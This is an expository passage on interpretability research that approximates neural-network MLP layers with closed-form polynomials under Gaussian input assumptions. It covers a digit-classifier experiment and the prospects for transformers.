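A polynomial can also approximate an ordinary MLP layer without any change to the model. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive the polynomial with the smallest average squared error, assuming the layer's inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and covariance. Choosing a Gaussian requires fewer further assumptions about the data than choosing any other distribution with that mean and covariance. It also makes the mathematics manageable, because every pre-activation is then Gaussian too.

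For a ReLU neuron whose pre-activation z follows a standard normal distribution, the best quadratic is

0.20 + 0.5z + 0.20z².

The quadratic explains 97% of the variance in the output, compared with 73% for the best straight line. It is almost exact at z = 2 and z = −2, but at z = −4 it gives about 1.4 instead of 0. A good average fit can therefore be far off on unusual inputs. With Gaussian inputs, one can approximate each neuron this way and add up the results. The sum is a quadratic form plus linear and constant terms, so the eigenvector analysis of a bilinear layer applies to it.

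Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on handwritten digits. Their quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs on artificial images drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, with one component for each digit.

The quadratic fit was also only partly in closed form. A 784-pixel image has 307,720 distinct products of two pixels, so solving for the best quadratic under the mixture would require a matrix with about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg instead started from the exact solution for a standard Gaussian and finished the fit by gradient descent. They consider quadratics the practical limit because higher-order polynomials need far more coefficients.

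The linear approximation captured something the original network relied on. When Belrose and Rigg used it to choose four of the 784 input dimensions to remove, the ReLU network's accuracy fell below 50%. Removing ten reduced accuracy almost to chance, although people could still read the digits.

There is little reason yet to expect such a close fit in language models. Belrose and Rigg leave transformers to future work, and transformer activations are far from Gaussian. In Whipp's tests on small language models, adding a limited set of products to the best linear map barely improved the fit. A full quadratic has many more terms and might do better. For example, it could reproduce the "Golden Gate" neuron exactly, because half the product of two yes-or-no conditions is 0.5 when both hold and zero otherwise. A neuron that required three words would need a cubic term, though.
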